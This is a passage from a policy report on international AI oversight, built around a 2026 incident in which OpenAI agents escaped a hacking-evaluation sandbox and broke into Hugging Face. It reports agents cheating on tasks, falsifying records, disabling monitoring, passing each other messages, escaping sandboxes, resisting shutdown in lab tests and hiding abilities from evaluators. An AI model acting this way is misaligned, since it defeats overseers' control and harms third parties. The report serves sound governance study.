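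Common methods could still have made the test itself safer. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents that started looking for ways to cheat had usually been given a task that was accidentally impossible. An agreed procedure for checking tasks beforehand might have given agents less reason to cheat. Wijk and colleagues also found that agents had falsified small parts of about 7% of the records examined, so evaluators need records that the model cannot alter.

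More testing also adds risk. If twenty institutes run hacking tests with the filters off, agents could escape from twenty more places, and many of those institutes would have less money for security than OpenAI. States would probably do better to let a few well-protected sites run the most dangerous tests and share the results.

### Safeguards and standards

A shared measure sets out what developers must do, and a standard sets out how well they must do it and how they can prove it. If the measure is to keep agents contained during tests, the standard would list the separate barriers a sandbox needs, how often someone must try to break them and what records to keep.

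The existing standards are mostly more general. ISO/IEC 42001 is a management standard, and ISO/IEC 23894 gives guidance on managing AI risks. ISO/IEC 17025, which is much older than frontier AI, sets out how a laboratory in any field can show that it is competent to run tests, and could be a starting point for recognising AI evaluators across borders. But none of the three specifies how secure a sandbox must be for a model that is good at hacking.

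In July OpenAI called its test environment "highly isolated", and in November California called it "flawed and exploitable". Without an agreed standard, a judge has little basis for assessing either description. HSF Kramer expects future disputes to depend on the record of which safeguards were in place and why, and a standard would specify what that record should contain.

It is less clear that a standard would have prevented the break-in. The agents used a previously unknown weakness, which an auditor with a checklist could easily have missed. A good standard would require several barriers that work independently, since any one of them can fail, and this is also one of the lessons OpenAI drew. A new ISO standard usually takes about three years, so by late 2027 states could realistically agree on which existing standards to use and ask experts to write the missing one.

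### Transparency and incident reporting

Transparency covers what developers routinely tell outsiders, such as how they test their models and what safeguards they use. For example, since 2025 the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, has published companies' own answers to a common questionnaire about how they apply the G7's Hiroshima code of conduct for advanced AI. Taking part is voluntary. Such answers could have shown whether OpenAI had a rule for stopping tests, but probably not whether staff followed it on 27 June.

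Incident reporting means telling authorities or other states about serious failures and near misses. Several laws required something like it in July 2026, but they fitted this case badly:

- **Data protection and cybersecurity law** mostly puts the duty on the victim. HSF Kramer explains that under European data protection rules, an organisation that loses control of personal data normally has 72 hours to notify its regulator, whether the attacker is a person or an AI agent.
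- **The EU's AI Act** puts a duty on the developer of the most capable models, which must report serious incidents "without undue delay". The code of practice gives five days for cybersecurity breaches and fifteen for serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*.
- **California's AI law** gives large developers 15 days to report a "critical safety incident". Loss of control counts only if it causes death or injury, as the law firm O’Melveny summarises it, and KQED notes that the law excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running.

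Lawyers disagree about whether the European duty applied. Küsters thinks it probably did not, because the Act exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market. The code's commitments, however, cover a model's whole life, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, and OpenAI has signed the code. But the code is voluntary, and it is doubtful that it can extend the law it explains. Stanciuc reports that people familiar with the Commission's thinking told Bloomberg the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research.

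In August OpenAI itself asked California to close the gap in its law by extending it to models in training or evaluation, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. The proposal focuses on conduct that could get past another organisation's security and expose confidential information. That fits the attack on Hugging Face, but perhaps not the warning signs inside OpenAI's own systems.

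An international rule could have made the most difference when those signs appeared. If developers had to report near misses within five days, what triggered a report would matter more than the deadline. If the five days had started when OpenAI found the compromised internal service on 5 July, the report would have been due on 10 July, one day before the attack on Hugging Face began and too late to be much use. If they had started around 26 May, when a team first saw agents reaching the internet, the report would have been due almost six weeks before the attack.

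An early report would have helped only if somebody acted on it. A regulator would have needed the expertise to see why it was alarming that agents were leaving each other messages, and a national law allowing it to order a halt. Other developers might have benefited more quickly. Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar escapes within days of OpenAI, and a confidential warning in June could have prompted all of them to check their own sandboxes.

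States would also need a shared definition. The European Commission (2025) notes in draft guidance that the AI Act defines a "serious incident" but not an "incident", and doesn't require reports of the latter. The OECD distinguishes incidents, which cause harm, from hazards, which plausibly could, and in 2025 it published a common format for reports. Its public monitor of AI incidents relies on news stories. One machine-written entry, the OECD's *OpenAI's Codex Persistent Mode Causes Security Incident at Hugging Face* (2026), attributes the break-in to a trial of a new mode for OpenAI's coding tool, but OpenAI traces it to the hacking evaluation. Reports from developers would be a much better source than the press.

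But companies have a reason to keep such reports short. California's complaint cites OpenAI's own publications against it, including its disclosure that some internal agents could switch off monitoring. A competitor that had published nothing would have given the state less to cite. One solution is to keep reports confidential and publish only the lessons. California will begin publishing anonymised yearly summaries in 2027. Confidentiality encourages companies to be candid about near misses, but it would be hard to defend after real harm, when victims need to know whom to hold responsible. States could protect companies that report near misses promptly, but not those that hide an attack on somebody else.

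Even a well-designed reporting rule depends on the developer noticing that something has gone wrong. In a separate case in the spring, OpenAI's agents took over a disused German wiki and left about 18,000 posts over two months. Outside researchers discovered the activity. OpenAI later filed a report with the European Commission, which would not say when the report had arrived.

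## What independent oversight could mean: nuclear, aviation, finance and climate bodies

An overseer that can look for problems itself does not have to wait for a developer to notice them. Guterres named no body for this job, but he compared AI with aviation, medicine and nuclear energy, three industries that he thinks got this right. According to a United Nations transcript, he had made a similar comparison in September 2025, saying that "from nuclear arms control to aviation safety" countries had agreed on rules and built institutions. He was more specific in 2023. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) lists him and the Pope among those who proposed an "IAEA for AI" that year, named after the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites around the world.

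The comparison is loose because national regulators are mainly responsible for holding makers to account in all three industries. No worldwide body licenses medicines. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration does. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) rates the FDA's accountability for medical devices that use AI as "strong", partly because the agency can recall a product or withdraw its authorisation. National regulators also license nuclear reactors, while IAEA inspectors mainly check that nobody has diverted nuclear material to make weapons. A government that took Guterres literally would therefore start by giving a national AI regulator the power to stop a dangerous model, and an international body could then check on the governments.

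Four existing bodies suggest what that might look like, though one of them inspects nobody.

| Body | Legal basis | Whom it examines | Most serious consequence | Time its checks took to develop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IAEA | A 1957 statute, the Non-Proliferation Treaty and an agreement with each state | States and their nuclear sites | Referral to the UN Security Council | 40 years to its present inspection rights |
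| International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) | The Chicago Convention, a 1944 treaty | National aviation regulators | Other countries ban the state's airlines | 52 years to regular, mandatory audits |
| Financial Action Task Force (FATF) | No treaty; the G7 countries set it up in 1989 | National laws and authorities | Public listing, after which foreign banks become wary | 11 years to its first blacklist |
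| Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) | No treaty; two UN bodies set it up in 1988 | Nobody | None | 2 years to its first report |

### Nuclear safeguards

The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 accepted that five countries had nuclear weapons, and the other members promised never to acquire them. Each of those other members must sign a safeguards agreement with the IAEA and declare all its nuclear material and where it is kept. Inspectors visit the sites, measure the material, seal containers, install cameras and compare what they find with the state's records. Many states have also accepted a 1997 additional protocol, which lets inspectors visit more places at short notice and take dust samples.

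*The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) explains that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) can ask for a special inspection if routine inspections and other information leave too many doubts. The IAEA's board of 35 governments can report a violation to the UN Security Council, which can impose sanctions.

These powers grew slowly. Belfield notes that the first safeguards, in the late 1950s and early 1960s, covered only research reactors and small power reactors. The 1997 protocol was a response to a failure in Iraq, which had accepted inspections of its declared sites while running a secret weapons programme. Inspectors uncovered it only after the 1991 Gulf War, and *Dial E for Ethical Enforcement* (2026) points out that they relied partly on intelligence agencies and whistleblowers.

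In North Korea, the IAEA succeeded at detection but failed at enforcement. Chemical analysis of samples that inspectors took in 1992 contradicted the country's account of how much plutonium it had produced, and the government could not refute the results. But North Korea refused a special inspection, and referral to the Security Council did not change that. It left the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006.

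*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) points out that nuclear treaty inspections verify only the claims of states without nuclear weapons. The United States and China accept some inspections voluntarily, but the treaty doesn't require them. This is the nuclear model's most awkward feature for AI, because an AI agency would have to inspect the countries that the nuclear system largely exempts. According to Xinhua, Guterres told the Security Council that the countries with the greatest AI capabilities carry the greatest responsibility.

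### Aviation audits

ICAO is a UN agency with 193 member states, which agree on minimum safety standards. Each government writes the standards into its own law or tells ICAO where its rules differ. Its national regulator then licenses pilots, certifies aircraft and inspects airlines. ICAO's auditors examine the regulator by reading its laws and files, interviewing its staff and checking whether it has enough qualified inspectors. ICAO publishes the results.

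ICAO cannot ground an aircraft, so a bad audit matters mainly because other governments act on it. Trager and colleagues explain that the US regulator can ban airlines from countries that do not meet ICAO standards. China recognises foreign flight crews' licences only if they meet those standards. An airline that wants to fly to large markets therefore needs a competent regulator at home, which gives its government a reason to pay for one.

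The system can also help a weak regulator improve. ICAO audited the Kyrgyz Republic in 2016 and found a serious safety concern. Experts from Georgia, Turkey, Ukraine and the United States then trained staff there, and France, the United Kingdom and Singapore donated courses. ICAO later declared the concern resolved.

The Boeing 737 MAX is the more worrying precedent. The US regulator certified the aircraft after leaving much of the checking to Boeing's own employees, and most other countries relied on its judgement. Two crashes in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people. ICAO's audits were unlikely to catch the fault, because they examine a regulator's procedures and staffing, and the problem lay in one piece of software on one aircraft. After the second crash, China grounded the aircraft two days before the United States did. Countries that relied on an American test of an American AI model would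 face a similar risk and would want to keep the power to refuse the model.

### Financial peer review

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) fights money laundering and terrorist financing. It has about 40 members, and regional partner bodies extend its work to more than 200 countries and territories. Its recommendations are not legally binding, but officials from other countries review each country in turn. They study its laws, spend about two weeks there interviewing regulators, police and banks, and write a report that the members debate.

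FATF reviewers assess whether a country's laws match the recommendations and, separately, whether those laws work. They judge how well the laws work against 11 defined outcomes, which makes it harder for a country to pass by copying a model law and ignoring it. A country with serious weaknesses goes on a public "grey list" and agrees to a plan for fixing them. FATF reserves its "black list" for the worst cases.

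A FATF listing can be expensive for a country, though it costs FATF very little. Foreign banks ask more questions about payments from a listed country, charge more or drop customers there. Many states outside FATF's full membership adopt its standards because they see them as in their interest, according to *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023). South Africa went on the grey list in February 2023, worked through 22 required actions and came off in October 2025.

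Peer review can still miss what happens inside a company. Between 2007 and 2015, about €200 billion from foreign customers, much of it suspicious, passed through the small Estonian branch of Denmark's Danske Bank. Denmark and Estonia both belonged to the peer-review system, but it was an employee who raised the alarm inside the bank. FATF's lists also consist mostly of smaller and poorer economies. For example, FATF suspended Russia's membership in 2023 but did not blacklist it, despite Ukraine's requests.

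### Climate assessments

Governments nominate the scientists who assess published climate research for the IPCC. Government delegates then go through the summary line by line, but cannot insert a claim that contradicts the scientists' full report. Ho and colleagues describe a recent assessment that 234 scientists from 66 countries wrote using 14,000 papers. The IPCC cannot enter a power station or demand a company's data, and its assessments do not pass or fail countries.

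The IPCC has been influential. Its first report, in 1990, gave governments a common basis for negotiating the UN climate convention, which they adopted two years later. It has also made mistakes. A 2007 report wrongly said that Himalayan glaciers could disappear by 2035, and the IPCC did not acknowledge the error until 2010.

An AI body built this way would have a bigger problem, because much of the best evidence about frontier models is in companies' private files. Before Hugging Face announced the break-in, a panel could not have learned from published papers about the agents that OpenAI staff had seen reaching the internet in May. The UN's Scientific Panel has the same limit.

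### The argument over an "IAEA for AI"

Ho and colleagues order the options for monitoring by how intrusive they are. States could report on themselves, as they do under the Paris climate agreement. An outside body could examine their laws and regulators, as ICAO and FATF do. The most intrusive option is for inspectors to visit large data centres. They warn that more intrusive monitoring is harder to agree on.

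Many proposals call for an international AI agency. The Elders, a group of former world leaders that includes Guterres's predecessor Ban Ki-moon, want states to ask the UN's International Law Commission to draft a treaty creating an AI safety agency. Belfield's proposal would build up to an agency in stages. National AI safety institutes would first test models and share results, then governments would agree on common safeguards, and only later would an international agency audit data centres. A second agreement would let only compliant countries import the most advanced chips. Like the IAEA, the agency would also help spread the technology's benefits, so countries with nothing to inspect would have a reason to join.

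*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons from nuclear history, and many of them give reasons to doubt that the IAEA is a good model for AI. Software is harder to find and control than uranium. AI also changes faster than institutions do, and private companies lead its development. Governments had all seen what happened to Hiroshima by the time the IAEA was founded in 1957, but governments today still disagree about how dangerous AI is.

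Belfield rejects the criticism that the IAEA has failed, answering that most assessments judge it a success and that 178 of the UN's 193 members belong to it. He accepts that states need more agreement about the risks of AI, but expects evaluations to supply the evidence. This looks optimistic so far. The evaluation at OpenAI in July 2026 produced striking evidence, yet two months later Trump was still dismissing fears about the risks.

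His best reply is that although a finished model is easy to copy, training a frontier model takes enormous buildings, a lot of electricity and chips that few companies can make. Many steps in the chip supply chain have only one to three suppliers, whereas export-controlled nuclear goods each have 6 to 59 manufacturers. On this measure, AI may be easier to control than nuclear technology.

That holds only while dangerous models need huge amounts of computing, an assumption Belfield states openly. Ho and colleagues cite estimates that the computing cost of training a model to a given level of performance falls about tenfold every two years. At that rate, matching a model that cost $100 million to train in 2023 would cost $10 million in 2025 and $1 million in 2027. Inspectors who watched only the most expensive projects would soon miss models as capable as the ones that first worried them. If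 they kept lowering the threshold, they would have to inspect far more companies.

Hatz defends the nuclear comparison differently, arguing that it can be useful even where the two technologies differ, because failures also offer lessons. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, which would have put dangerous nuclear activities under an international authority. The Soviet Union rejected it, and one of the works Hatz reviews attributes this to a belief that the plan would lock in American dominance. China could see an AI framework the same way if it froze the American lead. The same work argues that the Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only once both superpowers felt vulnerable and wanted to stop other countries from getting the bomb.

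### What inspectors could count

Nuclear inspectors can settle many disputes by taking measurements. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) gives the example of the SS-20 and the SS-25, two Soviet missiles that looked the same from outside. A 1987 treaty banned only the SS-20, and inspectors could tell the two apart by measuring radiation because their warheads differed. No comparable instrument can show that an AI model is dangerous before it does harm.

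Researchers have therefore looked for other things to check, starting with computing clusters, the large groups of connected chips that train and run models. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides the inspectors' job into confirming that a developer used its declared chips as it says and confirming that nobody is hiding other chips.

The first check compares the computing time a cluster could supply with the time recorded by its developer. Suppose a developer declares a cluster of 10,000 chips. Over 90 days, the cluster can supply 10,000 × 90 × 24 = 21.6 million chip-hours. If the developer's records account for 19 million, inspectors would ask about the remaining 2.6 million, about what 1,200 chips could supply in the same period. Those chips may have been idle, so inspectors would compare the records with measurements of the cluster's electricity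 use.

Inspectors could check a training run by repeating a small part of it and comparing the result with the developer's records. To check a model test, they would need to confirm that the developer reported the real score and tested the same model it released, since a company could otherwise send evaluators a weaker version.

Finding hidden chips is harder. Large clusters give off heat and use a lot of power, which satellites and electricity companies may detect, but a country could spread chips across smaller sites. A registry that tracks each advanced chip from the factory onwards would help, although it would not initially cover chips already sold.

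Baker and colleagues describe six ways to gather evidence:

- security features inside the chips
- devices that intercept data travelling between chips
- sensors that measure things such as power use
- protected channels for whistleblowers
- interviews with staff
- national intelligence

They conclude that determined states could get around the first three until engineers have done much more work on them. The last three could start sooner, but nobody knows how well they would work against a government that pressures its scientists to lie.

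*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) says that on-site inspectors could make up for some of the missing technology. A draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), goes furthest and would require continuous on-site checks of how declared clusters use their chips. It notes that American meat producers already cannot slaughter animals without government inspectors present. That is a fair precedent for domestic law, but it does not cover inspectors who answer to a foreign rival.

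Counting chips would probably have done little to prevent the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI was running a planned evaluation, so its total chip use might have looked normal while agents were taking over an internal service. Chip-hours missing from a ledger are a better clue to a secret training run than to an accident in a known test. Interviews and a whistleblower channel would have had a better chance of preventing the break-in, since some employees had seen warning signs in May.

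Inspectors also learn little about new ideas from counting chips, although a better training method can produce a stronger model without a bigger cluster. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) examines how governments could verify limits on research itself. Such verification would be even more intrusive, because inspectors would have to follow what scientists are working on.

Even complete access may not settle whether a model is safe. Rost argues that such access works for simple systems, such as the statistical tools some American courts use in sentencing, but that recent frontier models can recognise a test and change their behaviour. An inspector could then prove that a test took place and that the score was genuine, and still be wrong about what the model will do afterwards.

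### Trade secrets and national security

An inspector who understands a frontier model well enough to judge it may also learn how to build one. Trager and colleagues give the example of a discovery that makes training ten times more efficient. An international regulator would need to know about it to set sensible limits on computing power, but the information could then reach competitors and rival governments. Some states probably used the IAEA to learn technological secrets.

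National security makes inspections harder still. If a military or intelligence agency uses the same data centre as civilian customers, its government is unlikely to admit foreign inspectors. Trager and colleagues leave military AI out of their proposal, which makes agreement easier, but a state could then avoid inspection by calling a project military.

Technology may eventually reduce the conflict. Belfield describes a scheme in which an auditor sends mathematical puzzles to randomly chosen chips. A chip busy with an undeclared training run would answer late, and the auditor would learn only that it was busy. Baker and colleagues suggest that rival states could jointly secure a small cluster to analyse sensitive records while keeping them confidential. Nobody has yet tested such systems against a state determined to cheat.

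Confidentiality rules can help in the meantime. After its failure in Iraq, the IAEA began to use information from national intelligence services, but it let only a few staff see this information, made them sign confidentiality agreements and punished leaks. Trager and colleagues think similar rules would persuade AI powers to share some information, though not their most valuable secrets.

The simplest protection is for each country's regulator to inspect its developers and for an international body to inspect the regulator. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) stresses that a domestic regulator and an international treaty body need quite different things from checks on chips. A domestic regulator can demand documents and prosecute a company that forges them, so it depends less on tamper-proof technology. But other countries then have to trust that regulator, as they trusted the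 American one when it certified the 737 MAX.

### Why the finance model suits a framework without a treaty

Gill has said that the framework will not be a treaty. That largely rules out the nuclear model, because IAEA inspectors can enter a site only if the state has given them a legal right to do so. A non-binding text could encourage states to invite inspectors, but a state could withdraw the invitation as soon as the inspectors found something. ICAO's standards also rest on a treaty. FATF can work without one because its reviewers need only a government's cooperation, and the pressure comes from banks and regulators in other countries.

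Trager and colleagues combine the aviation and finance models in a proposed International AI Organization, which would certify countries rather than companies. Participating states would ban imports of products that contain AI from uncertified countries, and could also refuse to sell those countries advanced chips. To be certified, a country would have to write the same restrictions into its own law. Enforcement would then be automatic unless governments acted to stop it, whereas punishing a violator normally requires political will. A country without the necessary experts could ask the organisation to inspect companies on its behalf.

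They suggest that states could agree on the structure of such a regime within six months of a summit and develop the standards separately. Six months seems ambitious, but separating the two tasks would suit Guterres's timetable.

Peer reviewers under the framework might ask whether an authority in the country can enter a developer's premises, read unedited records, learn of near misses and stop a test. Following FATF, they would then ask whether it had ever done so. If they had examined the United States in July 2026, they would have found 15 states asking OpenAI by letter to stop its tests, and a Californian reporting law that did not cover the evaluation. They could have reached a damning conclusion without access to any of OpenAI's secrets.

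It is much less clear what would follow a bad review. FATF's lists work because most countries need the big financial centres more than those centres need them. With AI, the countries acting on a review would depend on the developers being reviewed. A country that refused American models because of a bad review could hurt its own companies and hospitals more than it hurt the developers. The European Union is a large enough market for its refusal to put pressure on developers, and a group of smaller countries that bought together might be too. If no buyers acted on it, a public list would do little more than embarrass the developers.

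FATF also moved quickly partly because it started small. It had 16 members at first, wrote its recommendations within a year and then pressed other countries to follow rules they had not helped write. That route conflicts with Guterres's wish for inclusion, but states could write the criteria together and a few could volunteer to be reviewed first. The volunteers would have to include the United States or China for those first reviews to cover most frontier developers.

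## The UN's scientific panel on AI: what it can supply

States would have to agree on what counts as a dangerous capability, and how good the evidence for it is, before anyone could review how well a country oversees AI. The Scientific Panel could help with both. It has 40 experts and a mandate from the General Assembly, but no power over companies or governments.

### Mandate and members

The UN General Assembly created the Panel through resolution 79/325, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning*, which states adopted without a vote on 26 August 2025. The Panel's job is "synthesizing and analysing existing research" on the opportunities, risks and impacts of AI, excluding military AI. It publishes one summary report a year, presents it at the Global Dialogue and can add shorter thematic briefs when it considers them necessary. Its reports must be "policy-relevant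 but non-prescriptive", so it can describe what a policy would probably achieve but cannot tell governments to adopt it.

The Secretary-General ran an open call, which drew more than 2,600 applicants from over 140 countries, according to the United Nations' *FAQ* on the Panel. He recommended 40 people, whom the Assembly then appointed for three years. The resolution allows at most two members with the same nationality or affiliation and bars UN employees. It also asks for a balance of regions and sexes, and for "due consideration" of candidates nominated by governments. The members elected two co-chairs: Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist who won the Turing Award, and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize.

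Two of the panel's members are American and two are Chinese. All members serve in a personal capacity and have promised not to take instructions from any government, so their presence doesn't commit the US or China to anything.

Candidates must disclose financial, professional and personal interests when nominated, and members must keep disclosing them after appointment. But the resolution does not require the UN to publish these disclosures and has no rule on when a member should stay out of a discussion. In *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, Oweke counts four members whose main jobs are at big American technology companies. Oweke, who used to negotiate on AI at the UN for a bloc of 134 developing countries, adds that states could not agree on detailed working rules and left the Panel to write its own.

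### The vote on the members

The Assembly appointed the panel's members on 12 February 2026 by 117 votes to 2. Paraguay and the United States, which had asked for the recorded vote, voted against. Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, and the other 72 member states did not vote.

The American delegate called the Panel and the Global Dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence" and urged the UN to focus on peace, human rights and humanitarian aid, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. The Philippine outlet Inquirer Plus reports that the United States also would not cede authority over AI to bodies that authoritarian governments might influence, and that it disliked the "nontransparent way" the UN had chosen the Panel's members.

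Ukraine supported the Panel but objected to the expert Russia had nominated, citing his links to a large state-owned bank. Because the Assembly voted on the whole list, Ukraine could not reject him separately. The UN's summary of the meeting gives no reason for the votes of Paraguay and Tunisia.

The charge of overreach is hard to justify, because the panel only summarises research. The complaint about selection is stronger, since the Assembly could only accept or reject a finished list. Either way, a state that objected this strongly to a panel without powers would probably object more to one with powers.

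### What the first report found

The Panel first met in March 2026, published its *Preliminary Report* on 1 July and presented it at the Global Dialogue in Geneva the following week. Its first comprehensive report is due in time for the second Dialogue, in New York in May 2027.

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) concluded that AI's capabilities were advancing faster than people could measure or govern them. On Humanity's Last Exam, a test of 2,500 questions written to be hard for AI, the best score rose from 8% to 45% in 16 months. One study found that the length of software tasks leading systems could complete was doubling every four to seven months. A model found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. With the help of such models, the makers of the Firefox browser fixed 423 security bugs in April 2026, compared with 20 to 30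 in a typical month of 2025. Attackers could use the same ability to find and exploit flaws.

The Panel also described serious weaknesses. In Tigrinya, which 7 to 9 million people speak in Eritrea and northern Ethiopia, machine translation turned "intravenous antibiotics" into "intravenous insecticides".

Some of the risks it covered are already causing harm, such as AI-generated sexual images of children and chatbots that encourage suicidal thoughts. Others concern what more capable systems might do. AI could help people with little expertise carry out cyberattacks or build biological weapons, and nobody has a reliable method for controlling highly autonomous agents. In laboratory tests, AI systems have violated safety instructions in order to avoid being shut down. Leading models are also getting better at recognising tests, which would let them hide a dangerous ability from an evaluator.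 A week after the Panel published these warnings, OpenAI's agents escaped from their sandbox.

The Panel found that developers design most of the tests of their own models, set their own danger levels and choose most of the test data that government experts see. More than 40 types of governance instrument exist, from laws to codes of ethics, but people rarely measure whether they work. Governments therefore face what the Panel calls an "evidence dilemma", because by the time they have good evidence of a danger, it may be too late to prevent it.

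The Panel wants evaluators to test the whole system people will use, including its tools, surroundings and users, because testing the model alone can miss what an agent does with internet access. This finding applies directly to common testing.

### How sure the Panel was

The Panel did not grade its evidence on a formal scale. In IPCC reports, by comparison, "likely" means a probability of at least 66%. The Panel wrote only that its members broadly agreed and that none of them had to endorse every point. A diplomat reading the report cannot easily tell a finding that many teams have repeated from one that rests on a single experiment.

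Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026), in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report*, criticise the Panel for smoothing over disagreements that it was supposed to document. Virginia Dignum sat on the UN advisory body that proposed the Panel, so she is not hostile to the idea. The criticism is only partly fair. On jobs, the Panel reported both an American study that found a relative decline of roughly 15% in employment among young workers in exposed occupations and Danish data that show almost no effect. But it gave no similar range of views on whether people will lose control of AI agents. Experts disagree about that too, and anyone designing a framework on frontier models would need to know how much.

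The Panel was more open about what it could not establish. It could not tell whether AI's gains on individual tasks will raise productivity across whole economies, or what will happen to jobs overall. Two other gaps matter more for Guterres's proposal:

- Studies suggest that AI is lowering the expertise someone needs to make a biological weapon, but the Panel could not establish how large the danger is or when it would become real.
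- It found little evidence on which governance instruments work, so it could not yet tell states which safeguards to copy.

### The International AI Safety Report

Governments had a scientific report on AI risks before the Panel existed. Bengio also chairs the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the second edition of a series that grew out of an AI summit the United Kingdom hosted in 2023. The UK's AI Security Institute provides the report's secretariat, and participating governments send representatives to an advisory panel. Like the UN Panel, the report makes no specific policy recommendations, as the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *International AI safety report 2026* (2025) points out.

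The Safety Report focuses on the risks of general-purpose AI. The UN Panel also covers benefits, such as crop forecasts and medical screening, and the General Assembly appoints its members. States that did not take part in the Safety Report have more reason to accept the Panel's work as a starting point. The Safety Report, however, offers more detail on the frontier models that the framework would probably cover.

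The Panel's report cites the Safety Report for several of its main points about safeguards, including the evidence dilemma. The two reports also share a chair and draw on many of the same studies, so governments should not count agreement between them as two separate confirmations. Tucker and colleagues also suspect that the Panel gave so much space to frontier AI because some of its best-known members work on it.

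### Definitions, thresholds and a common picture of risk

The Panel's first thematic brief gives the clearest idea of what the Panel could contribute. It appeared on 21 September 2026, two months after OpenAI admitted its role in the Hugging Face break-in. According to the United Nations' *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), people have lost control of an AI system that acts on its own when they "cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop" it.

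A definition like this could change who has to report what. The break-in fell outside California's reporting rule partly because it injured nobody. Under the Panel's wording it would count, because OpenAI's staff had failed to keep the agents inside the sandbox. States could copy the definition into the framework without further work from the Panel.

The brief also gave governments a shared account of a complicated event. Bengio explained that three conditions had come together: the agents had a goal that their developers did not intend, they were able to pursue it, and their environment let them. The Panel kept this separate from its discussion of what stronger agents might do later. It did not predict a severe loss of control, but it did not treat the uncertainty as reassuring either. A foreign ministry with no AI specialists could use this account in a negotiation. According to UNIN's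 *Thematic Brief on AI Capacity-Building*, a second brief, in November, covered what countries need in order to benefit from AI.

Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026) argue in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior* that the Panel's brief treats a failure of corporate oversight as a technical mystery and neglects ordinary company liability. The Panel did acknowledge that people had overlooked basic cybersecurity practices, but it considered the agents' behaviour the graver concern. The disagreement affects how states would write a reporting rule. In OpenAI's case, agents behaved unexpectedly, and the company resumed dangerous tests without understanding what had gone wrong. A rule that covered only unexpected behaviour by agents would not require a company to report that it had resumed the tests.

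Capability thresholds are harder for the Panel to supply. It could report that models which solve a certain share of a set of hacking tasks have also broken into real company networks without help, but it could not tell states to demand stronger safeguards at that score. The IPCC similarly describes what 1.5°C or 2°C of warming would do, while governments choose the limit. The Panel could also warn states when a threshold has gone out of date. It has already found that models get almost perfect scores on a growing number of tests, which means those tests can no longer be used to compare strong models.

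The Panel does not yet have the evidence to support a threshold for biological weapons. States could wait for better studies or set a cautious threshold now and revise it later, but choosing between these is a political decision about how much risk to accept.

### Testing, data and compliance

The Panel cannot do any of the three main jobs of an overseer under its present mandate.

| Job | What resolution 79/325 allows | What a new resolution would have to add |
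|---|---|---|
| Test models | Analysis of research that others have done | Authority to run or commission tests, with a budget and secure facilities |
| Demand data from companies | Informal consultation, which a company can refuse | A procedure for requests, confidentiality rules and a call for national laws that oblige companies to answer |
| Judge compliance | Non-prescriptive reports | Specific requirements, a review procedure and a right of reply |

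Testing would be the easiest to arrange. National AI safety institutes already test models, and the Panel can analyse whatever they publish. A new resolution could let the Panel ask several institutes to run the same test and compare the results, so the UN would not need to build its own laboratory. The work would still need funding. The current resolution directs the Secretary-General to support the Panel "within existing resources" and encourages voluntary contributions, which have so far come from Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, a private donor.

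Assembly resolutions do not bind states or companies, so they could not give the Panel the power to demand data. The Assembly could ask governments to pass laws that require developers to answer the Panel's questions. For most frontier models, this would depend on the United States and China passing such laws. A company could also volunteer confidential records, but other scientists could not check the conclusions the Panel drew from them.

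No framework exists yet, so there is no compliance to assess. The Panel plans a brief on how well AI governance instruments work, which is probably as close to assessing compliance as its mandate allows. It might find, for example, that short reporting deadlines produce hasty and useless reports, but it could not rule that a particular company or country had missed a deadline.

The resolution lets the Assembly decide on the Panel's future, including its mandate, when it reviews the Global Digital Compact at its 82nd session. That session opens in September 2027, about two months before Guterres's deadline. A majority could vote to give the Panel powers even if the United States objected. But after adopting the compact, states took 17 months to appoint even the current Panel, which has no powers.

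### Whether scientists should also be overseers

There are good reasons to leave the Panel without enforcement powers. Oweke argues that a scientific body needs to be close enough to governments to be useful to them and free enough to report what they would rather not hear. If a finding could lead to sanctions or a ban on a product, governments and companies would fight over the wording of the Panel's reports and the appointment of its members. Companies would also share less information with the Panel.

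Scientific assessment and oversight also call for different habits. A scientist can say that the evidence is too weak and wait for more, while an overseer often has to decide by a deadline whether a test may continue. A panel that both set and enforced a threshold might also be slow to admit that it had chosen the wrong one. American aviation separates the roles for a similar reason. The National Transportation Safety Board investigates crashes but does not regulate airlines, which leaves it free to criticise the regulator.

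So far the Panel has more freedom from governments than the IPCC, whose summaries they must approve line by line. The UN says that nobody in the organization reviews or approves the Panel's findings. But Gill coordinates the Panel's secretariat and also promotes Guterres's framework, so a government that dislikes the framework could accuse the Panel of supplying arguments for it. According to Oweke, states had not wanted to give the secretariat to Gill's office. The staff who help draft the reports answer to the Panel on their content, but Tucker and colleagues want a clearer separation.

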